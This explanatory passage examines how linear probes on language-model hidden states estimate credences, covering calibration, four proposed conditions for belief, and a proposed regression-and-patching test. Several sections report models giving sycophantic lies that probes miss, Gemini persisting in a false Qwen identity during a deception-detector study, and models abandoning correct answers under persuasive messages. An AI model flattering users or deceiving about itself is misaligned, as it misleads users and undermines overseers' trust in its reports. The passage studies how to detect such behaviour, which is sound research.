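A probe's probabilities depend partly on which claims the researcher uses to train it. A logistic probe assigns a hidden state h log-odds of w · h + b, and b reflects the share of true claims in the training set. If that share rises from 50% to 80% and the claims are otherwise similar, every log-odds rises by about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A state that scored 0.5 now scores 0.8, although the model has not changed.

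What a probe estimates also depends on its training labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict either whether an answer is correct or the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. If a model answers a question correctly in 35 of 50 attempts, the second target is 0.7, while the first is 1 or 0 for any one answer. A probe trained on the first target estimates the chance that an answer is correct, while one trained on the second estimates how often the model answers the question correctly. Neither target directly records the model's credence, and researchers have no such record to train on.

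Even perfect calibration would not show that a model has credences. Suppose a model only marks each claim as true or false, and 80% of the marks of each kind are correct. A probe that gave 0.8 to every claim marked true and 0.2 to every claim marked false would be perfectly calibrated, although the model has no degrees of belief. The 0.8 is the credence that an outside observer should have after seeing that a claim is marked true.

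Tests of whether a probe transfers to a new kind of prompt usually measure only how well it ranks true statements above false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their truth probe on plain text and tested it on statements in chat format, where its AUC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B. Because AUC depends only on ranking, a claim that scored 0.7 in plain text could still score 0.95 in a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

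### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition applies to claims on which the model should have true beliefs, such as well-known facts. For credences, it requires a good score under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual credence. The signals that survive misleading prompts often rank claims well, but researchers have rarely scored them with such a rule. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since anyone who controls a model's evidence could trick it into terrible beliefs, but they chose accuracy because it is much easier to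 test. Under a misleading prompt, a credence that follows false evidence could therefore be reasonable and still fail the accuracy condition.

Coherent credences roughly obey the laws of probability and don't change when a claim is rephrased. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker models. They fitted probes to affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones from six topics. The probes ranked the negated statements better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But a probe can rank claims correctly and still be incoherent, for example by giving a true claim 0.9 and its negation 0.4, when the two should add up to 1.

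Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers, which makes the test useful for studying misleading prompts. If a user's suggestion raises a model's credence in a claim, it should lower the credence in the negation by the same amount. If both rise, the prompt has changed something other than a credence, perhaps a general tendency to agree.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a truth direction fails this condition if it reverses with the subject, as the direction in Gemma did for chakras but not for general facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a failure more directly relevant to suggestions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was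 better in base models than in chat models, so later training may have separated them. These probes may also have missed a more general direction.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected from a model's states that a computation was running on corrupted input, but the layers that produced the answer apparently did not use this information. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the condition with a model asked what to take out in the rain. Pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" should make it less likely to recommend an umbrella. This test is stricter than checking whether the push changes a True or False answer, because the push has to affect a decision that depends on the claim.

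The signals that Mallen, Pandey and others found under misleading prompts meet some of these conditions, but none has met all four.

### The case for asking less

Many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation. Decision theorists infer credences from choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true considers P more likely. On this view, a model could have beliefs that no single direction encodes. If its choices changed with every prompt, a stable probe score would not show that it had a stable credence.

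Herrmann and Levinstein reply that language models show too little behaviour for this method. They argue that models have no clear preferences, that researchers cannot pay them for winning a bet, and that in 2024 models did little except produce text. This last point is weaker now that models use tools and carry out long tasks. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared what models say they believe with the actions they choose. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. Behaviour therefore doesn't point to one obvious credence either.

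Some practical uses don't require an unbiased credence. Someone picking the best of several answers needs only a good ranking and doesn't have to decide whether the signal is a belief. Calibration matters for deciding whether an answer is reliable enough to act on, or for combining it with other evidence. It matters more under an unfamiliar prompt, where nobody has labelled examples for resetting the threshold.

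### When a changed credence is an update

Calling a credence biased requires a standard for what it should have been. The credence under a neutral prompt is the obvious choice, but it is the wrong one if the misleading prompt contains evidence. The standard Bayesian rule is

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

Suppose a user is right about true/false claims four times out of five, and their errors are independent of the model's. If the user calls a claim false, the model's log-odds that it is true should fall by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A credence of 0.9 becomes 0.69, and a credence of 0.7 becomes 0.37, so in the second case the answer changes from true to false even though the update is correct. In most experiments on sycophancy every suggestion is wrong, but the model has no information that would reveal this. How far its credence should move depends on how reliable such suggestions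 usually are.

The four conditions do not address this problem because they concern a model's beliefs at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change within a conversation. A signal could meet all four conditions under each prompt separately and still move too far between prompts.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot assume a model keeps a belief from one context to the next. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. When they instead gave Gemini fictional scenarios from a dishonesty benchmark, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the role. They infer that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini is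 mistaken rather than lying when it says it is Qwen.

Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was merely following its system prompt, but rejected this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. However, a model that only follows instructions might behave the same way, since permission to stop role-playing applies more naturally to a prompt that told it to pretend. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it cannot show whether an internal signal of Gemini's real identity remained.

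False demonstrations raise a different problem, because a language model is first trained to predict text. After a dozen worked examples with flipped answers, another flipped answer is a sensible prediction. A probability of 0.95 for NO after the copper question could therefore be well calibrated as a forecast of the next word, but it is not a credence about copper. The examples provide little evidence about copper, so an internal credence in the claim should hardly change. An unbiased truth signal can thus disagree with a correct forecast, especially in base models, which are trained only to predict text.

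Many reported changes of belief cannot be classified as updates or biases. Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read texts from the opposing side. Those texts may contain good arguments, and most of the questions have no agreed answer. These results come from stronger commercial models than those used in most research on internal states, but the researchers measured only what the models said and did.

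With factual questions, it is at least clear whether a change is for the worse. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, showed six models messages that argued for wrong answers. After each message, they measured the probabilities of Yes and No in a separate prompt. GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answer on 84.0% of general questions but only 42.9% of medical ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 45.3% and 12.7%. Some of the movement might still be reasonable, because a reader who cannot check an invented statistic may give it some weight. Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence, so movement in response to repetition is a clearer sign of bias, but these scores average over repetition and three other kinds of appeal.

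### A proposed test

The test below, based on the designs of these studies, would address several of the problems together. It is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

A researcher would first fit a truth probe on claims under many kinds of prompt, including role-play and both right and wrong suggestions, so that truth does not coincide with the answer the prompt calls for, as Jayabahu recommends. She would then freeze the probe and present new claims under a neutral prompt and a misleading one. If xᵢ is the log-odds for claim i under the neutral prompt and yᵢ its log-odds under the misleading prompt, she would fit the line

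yᵢ = α + β · xᵢ + eᵢ

once for the probe and once for the output margin. The intercept α measures a shared offset. The slope β measures how far the differences between claims carry over. The scatter, which is the typical size of eᵢ, measures changes to individual claims that the line does not capture.

Suppose the neutral log-odds of four claims are 2, 1, −1 and −2 on both measures, and the first two claims are true. The three accounts then predict different results.

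| Where the bias enters | Measure | Log-odds under the misleading prompt | Intercept | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Margin | −1, −2, −4, −5 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Readout | Probe | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later layers | Margin | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Later layers | Probe | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth representation | Margin | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
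| Truth representation | Probe | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The test would also detect a loss of confidence that the AUC does not detect. With a slope of 0.1 and no scatter, the ranking is perfect, but a credence of 0.88 shrinks to 0.55. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 show only that the credences have not changed, so the researcher would also need to check whether they are calibrated under the neutral prompt.

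Real slopes would fall below 1 even if the misleading prompt had no effect, because the neutral log-odds also vary with the wording. If wording noise accounts for a fifth of their variance, the expected slope is 0.8. A fair baseline is therefore the slope between two neutral wordings of the same questions.

Suggestions require one more term. If a user's wrong suggestions move every claim by 3 in the direction of the suggestion, the four log-odds become −1, −2, 2 and 1. A single line then has a slope of −0.8 and a scatter of 0.95, which hides the fact that every claim moved by the same amount. The researcher could instead fit

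yᵢ = α + β · xᵢ + γ · sᵢ + eᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the user calls the claim true and −1 if the user calls it false. Half of the suggestions should be right, chosen at random, so that sᵢ does not simply mirror the truth. In the example, γ is 3 and β is 1.

The size of γ helps distinguish an update from a bias. It should be about 3 if the user is right 95% of the time, 1.39 if the user is right 80% of the time, and 0 if the prompt explains that a coin flip chose the suggestion. In the coin-flip case, a γ near 0 for the probe and well above 0 for the margin would be good evidence that the model's credence stayed unbiased while its answer was biased.

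The regression cannot show that the model uses the probe's signal, so the test also needs a patching step. The researcher should exchange the components along the probe's direction between a true and a false claim under the same prompt. Copying the signal from the neutral run of the same claim would have no effect if the misleading prompt had not changed that signal. Suppose the exchange lowers the true claim's probe score from 2 to −2. If the margin then falls from 2 to −1, and an equally large change in a random direction moves it by only 0.1, the model's answer depends on the exchanged component. If the margin stays at 2, the signal has no visible effect on the answer.

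Repeating the exchange under the misleading prompt would test the override account more directly. If a model judges each claim and then reverses its answer to match flipped examples, an exchange that makes a claim look true should make the model more likely to answer NO. If the later layers copy a user's suggestion instead, the exchange should have little effect.

The choice of layer matters. Shi and colleagues replaced the state before the answer with one from the original version of either the same item or a different item of the same type. In the last quarter of the layers, patches from the same item recovered the right answer at a rate of 0.87, and patches from a different item did so at a rate of 0.07. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the rates were 0.38 and 0.36. The late patches may mostly have swapped the answers themselves, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues,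 so the exchange should take place at a layer where the frozen probe already works but the answer is not yet readable.
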